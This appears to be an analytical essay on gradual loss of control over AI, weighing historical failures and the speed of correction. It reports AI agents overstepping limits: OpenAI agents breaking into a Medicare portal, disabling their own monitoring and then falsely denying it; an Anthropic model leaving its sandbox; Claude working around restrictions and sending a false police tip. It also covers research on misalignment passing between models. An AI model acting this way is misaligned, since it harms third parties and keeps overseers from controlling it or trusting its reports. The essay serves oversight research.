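Most models of gradual loss of control rely on assumptions about how quickly faults spread and how quickly people correct them. Recorded failures give some idea of the real rates. Official investigators have closely examined three older cases: a welfare scheme, an accounting system and a stock market crash. None of them involved modern AI. The AI agents that misbehaved in 2026 are more relevant, but most of the information about them comes from the companies that built them.

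### Robodebt

In July 2015, the Australian government started an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. ANU Reporter explains that the scheme spread each person's income evenly over the financial year and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who had no work for six months and then earned A$26,000 in the next six would average A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported no income. The software would count A$13,000 as hidden income, and the government would ask for money back.

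Averaging income works for people with a steady wage but tends to produce false debts for people who move in and out of work. Most errors were therefore in the same direction and did not cancel out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent public inquiry, found that the scheme began as a pilot and expanded in later budgets. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each.

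People noticed the fault early. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging and several oversight bodies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme still ran until November 2019, so about 35 of its 52 months came after 2016. The government stopped averaging while one woman's challenge to her debt was before the Federal Court, and later refunded money it had collected this way.

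Robodebt stopped producing false debts when officials stopped averaging people's incomes, so it had not crossed a threshold beyond which they could not correct it. But refunds could not undo all of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

EleutherAI's governability model assumes that developers halve the misbehaviour they know about roughly every four months. At that rate, less than 1% of a known fault would remain after 35 months, but Robodebt's central fault was still entirely unfixed. A government department counting on savings from a system has less reason to fix it than a company whose customers might leave. Repair rates therefore depend on an organisation's willingness to fix faults as well as its ability, and that willingness can stay close to zero for years.

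### Horizon

Around 2000, the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office held its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, responsible for these shortfalls. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 of them faced wrongful prosecution. Many more had to repay losses that did not exist, and around 10,000 people may be entitled to compensation, according to Costa Calida Radio's *Inquiry Finds ‘Unacceptable Conduct’ Behind Post Office Horizon Scandal*.

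The fault spread because every branch ran the same software and because the Post Office used Horizon's data as evidence against people who disputed that data. A subpostmaster who said the figures were wrong had no independent record to compare them with, and the imaginary insurer's managers don't have one either.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found that a number of senior staff knew the original system had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). The problem probably reinforced itself, because each conviction made the data look more trustworthy and made it harder to admit that the data was wrong.

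Correction came from outside the Post Office and took nearly two decades. Prosecutions based on data from its Horizon accounting system ran from 2000 to 2013. In December 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters sued, the High Court ruled that the original system had not been reliable, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions. "The Horizon Scandal is not one event," Railton, the Post Office's chair, wrote in *We apologise unreservedly*. He blamed choices many people made over two decades.

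Whether Horizon crossed a point of no return depends on whose control we mean. Some subpostmasters lost their homes or their freedom, and the inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides. Those losses are permanent. But the country still had courts, journalists and a parliament that did not depend on Horizon, and could still correct it.

### The flash crash

The crash of May 6, 2010, which Chin cites as a precedent, began with an incomplete instruction. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how a trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts linked to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each minute, the algorithm sold 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast it was selling. The sale was worth $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

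Linking sales to trading volume is usually sensible, because a busy market can absorb more. That day, however, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) began passing the contracts among themselves. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If these firms resell the same contracts to each other until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, although there are no more real buyers than before. A joint report by US market regulators concluded that heavy trading does not reliably show that a market can absorb more sales.

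As prices plunged, the exchange's safety mechanism paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to recover. The regulators published preliminary findings within twelve days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*) and a full report within five months.

Of the three older cases, only the flash crash looks like the crossing of a threshold. Once selling exceeded what buyers would absorb, it caused more selling. The crash was also the easiest of the three to reverse, and the market showed no lasting hysteresis. Robodebt and Horizon lasted for years without any threshold, because the people who could have stopped them chose not to. The crash was reversed sooner probably partly because wealthy investors saw it immediately, whereas the other two harmed people whom officials found easy to disbelieve.

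### AI agents in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. The best documented is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

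An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into the Medicare portal, which nobody had asked it to do, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but conflict with what the user wants (ASD, 2026).

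The delay had three parts:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI tells the agency that runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| The prime minister's office finds out | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

More than a third of the 92 days came after OpenAI found the breach. OpenAI's notice went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

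In another case, a group of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. A fault can therefore count as observed in the governability model while the people it affects know nothing about it.

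IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a similar incident in which an Anthropic model left its test environment and gained control of someone else's machine. The model stopped only when it had used up its computing allowance. Anthropic called this and three related incidents "serious", and more severe than anything it had previously reported about its models.

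In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. But it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

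Most of these agents seem to have pursued an assigned task too hard rather than resisted oversight. Two cases are closer to the uncooperative labour in the governability model. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

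Nobody can estimate from these cases how often such incidents happen. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching the records of billions of test and training runs, so serious incidents may be very rare, or the search may have missed most of them. The cluster in May and June could mean that agents got worse, or only that the search covered those months well. The incidents do show that capable agents sometimes cause small harms outside the company that runs them, and that months can pass before the victims find out.

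### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

A slow loss of influence might never produce a reportable incident. *Who's in Charge*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for this kind of loss in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest, so no researcher had to read private chats. In a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

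Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an AI service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. In typical examples, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy, or wrote romantic messages that a user sent unchanged.

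These figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group regretted messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

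About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, but people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

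The study also tested part of a possible reinforcing loop. If users like answers that weaken their judgement, and developers train AI on what users like, each new model could be worse than the last. Users did give more approval than average to conversations with disempowering potential. But developers usually train on the scores of a preference model, an AI that predicts which answers people would favour. When the researchers used one to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowerment, the share of disempowering answers barely changed. This suggests that training on scores from that preference model, at least, would do little to make new models more disempowering.

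This evidence concerns individuals in single conversations with one company's assistant. A person who lets Claude write a difficult message loses some control over that message, but their vote and job are unaffected. The evidence is therefore only indirect for the institutional loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Traits that pass between models

A fault can outlast the model it started in only if it passes to another model. Cloud, Le and colleagues found an effect called subliminal learning using number sequences, and later experiments tested whether more worrying traits can pass between models in the same way.

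*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher model that cheated at a computer chess game that nobody could win honestly. Students trained only on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. Students of teachers that did not cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number sequences alone does not explain the increase. Students also learned a rule with a hidden condition, though less completely. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and the students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names or no names.

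The second result matters more for oversight, because a tester who didn't know the condition could easily miss the behaviour. But no student fully matched its teacher, and Dubiński and colleagues got their main results by training students on the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next word or number, which carry much more information than the teacher's finished text. When they used only finished text to pass on the French rule, they needed 50 times as much data and got a weaker effect.

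In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models and found exceptions to two limits on subliminal learning that had seemed reassuring. Nief and colleagues had found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained the whole model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) had found no transfer between two different model families. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that when teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group. When teacher and student had different architectures, 14% did, and the effect in those students was typically much smaller.

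Simple differences in number frequency explain part of the effect. A teacher model that prefers a certain animal also uses some numbers more often than others. When Tang and colleagues generated sequences that copied only those frequencies, one family of models kept 40% to 92% of the effect and another kept 5% to 36%.

Filtering the teacher's text may not be enough to keep misalignment from passing to the student. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), it can pass even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it. Developers increasingly train models this way. None of these experiments shows how often misalignment passes by accident in commercial training, where data is far more varied.

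### Do the faults grow from one generation to the next?

A trait passed from model to model is dangerous in the long run only if it survives many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed one trait through ten generations. They trained a model to name the owl whenever it was asked to choose an animal, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences the owl-trained model had generated. They repeated this step, using each new student as the next teacher.

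| Generation | Answers that mention owls |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 21.1% |

After the first generation, the trait lost about a tenth of its strength per generation on average, a reproduction rate of about 0.9. That is low enough for a trait to fade without any repairs. Vo and colleagues describe a similar study by Roe and colleagues in which most of the seven traits held steady or weakened.

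The trait faded more slowly inside the models than in their answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that precede each conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed traces of the preference. Two of the three chains started from teachers chosen because they produced plenty of usable data, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain. But a filter removed every word from the training data, and each generation started again from the original model. Real AI development does neither, so a trait might persist longer there.

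Misalignment did grow in one experiment. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model to answer questions as it would if they were followed by a cue, such as the word "Excellent". They used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original model refused or answered safely. One 14-billion-parameter model's compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%. Even when a simulated user praised the refusals, compliance rose to as much as 64%. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest one tested.

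Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round of training amplifies the change. This is compounding, and it started from safe answers. But each round made a small update to one model rather than creating a successor, and the researchers reported results from the stage when misalignment was highest. With further training, the model eventually produced nonsense. Specially selected harmless prompts caused the problem, but randomly chosen ones did not. Nobody was trying to detect and repair the fault, as a developer would. The fault was a growing willingness to help with harmful requests, which is different from a tendency to evade oversight.

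Small faults, slow correction and some transmission between models are therefore on record. Outside the laboratory, nobody has yet documented a fault that grew from one generation of AI to the next, or a society that permanently lost the ability to correct its automated systems. The absence of permanent cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a society that had lost that ability would be unlikely to produce a record of the loss. Inquiries like those into Robodebt and Horizon need people who can still demand documents, question witnesses and publish what they find.

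## Corrective forces the models leave out

The victims of Robodebt and Horizon complained, sued and campaigned until courts and governments acted. Many accounts of gradual loss of control leave out this kind of response. In August 2026, Jedlička argued that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include the feedback that makes risks worse but neglect the feedback that would limit them.

Both accounts allow for some correction. Kasirzadeh's line of escalating risk dips whenever society partly recovers, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to intervene. But neither follows what happens when large numbers of people organise against the change. Jedlička blames this omission on technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an open door, in which people open the door by inventing something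 and then decide whether to walk through it.

### Five missing mechanisms

People act on what they believe about AI, and their actions can make those beliefs come true. Jedlička gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. Actions can also make a belief false, as when widespread fear of losing control leads people to restrain AI in time. But if every AI company believes its rivals will build a dangerous system anyway, each has a reason to build one first.

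Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, hunger strikes outside AI companies and attempts to corrupt training data. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers. But people whose jobs and savings depend on AI have a reason to defend it, and Jedlička imagines these "AI-loyalists" in open conflict with "anti-AI radicals".

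This shows that opposition is likely but doesn't show that it would work. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the machines, and Jedlička concedes that suppressing a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades. Failure also changes the protesters. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) describes a state in which a whole population has stopped taking part but is prepared to use radical methods. Such a society would look calm but would have lost its ordinary means of correction.

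Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. In 1846, the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and the width it chose later became standard in the United States too. Jedlička expects decisions about training data, safety rules and whether to let people download a model to have similarly lasting effects on later AI systems. Path dependence makes it more valuable to correct mistakes early, because they are harder to correct later. It doesn't correct them by itself, since a bad rule could last as long as a good one.

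Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls AI companies and public debate. This is a good reason to doubt that a loss of control would be the same everywhere, because a country that automated slowly would keep skills and institutions that others had lost. However, rivalry between countries can speed up AI development, and a government that controls AI tightly might use it against its own citizens.

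The last mechanism is psychological. People can become attached to machines. Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Such attachment would make people less willing to restrict AI, but reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat, would make them more willing. Some people who feel that an AI assistant is managing their lives may turn against it, while others may prefer its company to that of other people.

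Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which responses to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Backlash and protest alone do not qualify. He offers these mechanisms to widen the range of plausible futures, and doesn't estimate how strong any of them are. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape this one.

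### Slow adoption and resilience

Correction is easier if change is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species with its own plans. They distinguish between inventing a capability and putting it to use. A model may pass a medical exam long before hospitals have tested it, retrained their staff and satisfied regulators. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

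The faster insurers adopt a flawed claims system, the further it spreads before anyone discovers the flaw. Suppose they adopt it at an even pace, and the flaw takes three years to discover. If adoption takes 30 years, a tenth of insurers have the flaw by then. If it takes five years, three fifths of them do, and they have probably let more of their adjusters go.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people have many ways to control AI besides aligning it or having someone approve every decision, such as auditing and monitoring it, limiting its access, and installing fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong, like the pause that halted the flash crash. They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of failure. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Their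 objection fits the earlier finding that varied, loosely connected networks are less likely to collapse all at once.

In the May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. That may be right, but it does not rule out the thresholds in models of delegation and governability. Those thresholds depend on how capability compares with human skill, or how leakage compares with repair, and society could cross either kind even if capability rises smoothly. Narayanan and Kapoor kept to their approach in May 2026 when they addressed whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, urging people not to "skip the hard work of AI governance".

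The case for slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, including his own. These companies have few of the regulators, cautious customers and old computer systems that slow adoption in hospitals. So AI could take over the building of AI within a few years, even if insurers take decades to automate claims processing.

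### Opinion and behaviour in 2026

Jedlička's definition requires responses that redirect AI development, so it matters whether the events of 2026 changed what people did or only what they said.

Some companies changed their behaviour after incidents. In the October report that disclosed Claude's unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents hacked into outside companies, according to remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies gave something up, and neither waited for a law. But a company can lift its own restriction at any time. Anthropic's suspension also covered only evaluations, although some of the unintended actions had happened during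 ordinary internal use.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28 changed opinion more than behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers, and by early August Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The letter, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted in full, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that it asks for preparations and not for a slower pace now. Still, the signers' jobs depend on AI, so one might have expected them to be Jedlička's loyalists. Shortly before, other parts of the industry had organised an open letter defending models that anyone can download, which Anthropic did not sign.

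On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on reducing risks could keep up. Altman agreed within hours, and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

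*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the access of employees. The government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

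Anthropic has acted on some of this without waiting for Congress. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. The delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period of its own.

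They may not slow AI by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects:

| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous or transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
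| One six-week delay to initial training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the figures for waiting periods assume companies apply them throughout the period of rapid progress. The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The estimate also covers only lost time, not any improvement in security or alignment.

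David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He has a point about fixed costs, which would fall hardest on a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders. But the core proposals apply to frontier AI companies, so most businesses that adapt small models could be exempt. Lifland supports most of the proposals but wants the United States to pause AI research and then negotiate an international slowdown.

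AI also became a campaign issue in the US midterm elections. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Such a large majority is easier to get when the question doesn't mention trade-offs. Members of both parties had already introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, it would turn state rules on safety plans and incident reports into federal law. The elections changed who will sit in the Congress that meets in January 2027, but they have not yet changed what AI companies are required to do.

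2026 did not bring a social singularity by Jedlička's standard, but the year's events do count against the idea that society would slide towards a loss of control without objecting. The absence of a law after eleven weeks is weak evidence that correction will fail, because political correction is usually slow.

### Why correction could fail

Correction may still come too slowly. On EleutherAI's central path, the uncooperative share of AI labour passes 10% in about 28 months. Robodebt continued for about 35 months after it drew heavy public criticism. AI labour that doubled every five months would grow 128-fold in that time, so a government that responded at the same speed would be trying to correct a very different system from the one people had complained about.

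Competition also penalises companies that slow down. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up half of a three-month lead. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports growing concern among safety researchers that companies under this pressure are quietly raising the level of risk at which they act, and releasing advanced models without publishing safety evaluations. "Pacing the Frontier" gives the same pressure as a reason why no company or country wants to slow down alone.

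Amodei describes how competition can work in the other direction. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is corrective feedback through the job market, though the only evidence given for it is Amodei's own account. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers this a bad tradeoff while safety standards remain far too low.

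The institutions that correct AI may also come to depend on it. Suppose a regulator receives so many complaints about insurers that it uses AI to decide which ones its staff should read. If that AI applies the insurers' standard for reasonably refusing a claim, it will rank the most important complaints last. The regulator keeps all its legal powers but sees less and less reason to use them. EleutherAI describes the same danger in AI development, where people need AI to help them keep up with AI and lose that help if they fall behind.

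Correction won't necessarily weaken. AI could also help a regulator find patterns that no human reader would notice, and a court can order an insurer to hand over its records whatever the software recommends. The regulator is safest if it has people read a random sample of complaints, including those the AI ranked lowest.

### Adding a response to the governability model

EleutherAI says its model assumes a "static policy environment", in which developers never change the share of effort they devote to safety. EleutherAI suggests modelling policy responses too. A simple model of these responses shows how much they might matter.

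Suppose developers increase their monitoring as they observe more misbehaviour. Let $M$ be monitoring output relative to the central estimate, $u$ the uncooperative share of AI labour, and $O$ observability, so that the observed rate of misbehaviour is $Ou$. It is 2.5% today. A rule for the response is

$$M = 1 + g\left(\frac{Ou}{0.025}-1\right),$$

where $M$ never falls below 1 and $g$ is the strength of the response. If $g = 0$, policy is fixed. If $g = 1$, monitoring doubles when observed misbehaviour doubles. In the long run, observability becomes

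$$O = \frac{M(1-u)}{M(1-u)+cF+au},$$

with the other symbols as before. Solving the long-run equations gives the level at which the uncooperative share settles.

| Strength of response, $g$ | Central leakage | Leakage 1.3 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | No plateau; rises to 100% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 15% |
| 1 | 10% | 12% |

Even a half-strength response roughly halves the plateau and prevents the takeover that somewhat higher leakage would otherwise cause. The fixed-policy assumption therefore affects the outcome as much as many of the estimates that EleutherAI varies. With $g = 1$ and central leakage, monitoring grows to about 2.8 times its central level. This is nearly as large, and nearly as expensive, as the threefold increase that would keep the share below 10% if developers made it from the start.

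The developers' response never brings the share back down to today's 5%, because they relax as the problem shrinks. Their response also depends on what monitors can detect. If policy stays fixed, the true share rises about fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while the observed rate rises only 3.4-fold, to about 8.5%. People who judged the danger by the observed rate would respond too weakly. The equations also leave out delays in the response and the possibility that a company cuts its monitoring to get ahead.

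Slowing AI development would help by giving developers more time for repairs. If AI labour doubled every ten months instead of every five, and developers still halved known misbehaviour every four months, the plateau would fall from 25% to about 15% even without extra monitoring. The measures of 2026 are much smaller. At the same rate of repair, the two months that Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day waiting period would let developers fix about 29% of the misbehaviour they already knew about. Two weeks would let them fix about 8%, and two or three days less than 2%.

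## Mechanisms that could make the loss faster or harder to reverse

Slowing AI development would give people more time for repairs, but progress may speed up instead. EleutherAI's governability model also assumes that all uncooperative behaviour spreads equally well, that leakage stays constant, and that companies never let their safeguards weaken. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the model may be too optimistic.

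### Delays that run on the calendar

EleutherAI notes that the speed of AI progress cancels out of the governability model only because no process in the model happens at a fixed rate in calendar time. If a regulator shut down 2% of the remaining uncooperative labour each month, for example, it would remove about 10% per doubling of AI labour if each doubling took five months, but only about 6% if each took three.

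EleutherAI estimates that the doubling time is between three months, based on growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and seven months, based on growth in revenue. This table shows how much AI labour would grow while a government prepared its response.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 5-fold | 9-fold | 40-fold |
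| 2 years | 11-fold | 28-fold | 256-fold |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 147-fold | 4,096-fold |

Shortages of chips or electricity would probably slow growth before it reached the largest of these figures. But even moderate growth matters, because it makes the amount of uncooperative AI labour grow faster than its share of the total. On EleutherAI's central path, the share doubles from 5% to 10% in 28 months. Total AI labour grows about 49-fold over the same period, so the amount of uncooperative labour grows almost 100-fold.

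Official delays of two or three years are common. According to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*, completed British inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average, ranging from 45 days to more than 13 years. That average leaves out inquiries still running, and the Law Gazette reports that the government now puts the figure at five years. AI could help investigators read documents faster, but investigators must still give the people they criticise time to reply.

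Inquiries are rarely the quickest way to stop a fault, though. California already requires leading AI developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*).

Lawmakers can also postpone legal deadlines. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has delayed its rules for many high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The EU's rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI still took effect in August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem.

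Companies can also be slow to recognise a problem. On November 5, 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But AI labour that doubled every five months would have grown by about two thirds between July 15 and November 5.

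Anthropic has a related threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and said in a securities filing in early November that it might soon meet it. Within days, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it.

Some forecasters expect progress to get much faster. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its forecasts on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, AI able to replace those researchers could arrive before the EU's postponed rules start to apply in December 2027.

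Their main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

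Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warn that it may contain errors. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and they don't yet know why it was wrong. This is a good reason to take fast progress seriously and to avoid relying on precise dates.

Governments can avoid some delay by writing rules whose requirements increase automatically as AI use grows. For example, a law could require developers to devote a fixed share of their AI labour to monitoring, which would keep pace in a way that a fixed number of inspectors would not. The lengths of past inquiries have been measured, but the effect of such delays on control has only been calculated.

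### Uneven and volatile propagation

The governability model gives all uncooperative behaviour a single rate of self-propagation, but the average rises as the most persistent faults spread. If the rates have mean $\bar r$ and variance $V$, the mean after one generation is

$$\bar r + \frac{V}{\bar r}.$$

Suppose the mean reproduction rate is 1, EleutherAI's central estimate, but half of the behaviour reproduces at 0.8 and half at 1.2. The variance is 0.04, so the mean rises to 1.04 in one generation. On the central path, a steady rate of 1.04 is enough to cause a full takeover.

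This calculation leaves out two things that could protect people. First, accidental leakage keeps adding ordinary faults, which dilute the persistent ones. Second, cooperative behaviour also varies, and its most persistent kinds will spread too. If faults and cooperative behaviour vary equally, their average rates rise together and neither gains an advantage.

A fault can also spread widely once and then stop. EleutherAI imagines an attacker who spends $1,000 corrupting a dataset to control 0.01% of a model's responses. Those responses don't corrupt further datasets, so the attack doesn't sustain itself. For reasons like this, EleutherAI doesn't think that distinguishing more persistent behaviour from less persistent behaviour clearly implies higher risk.

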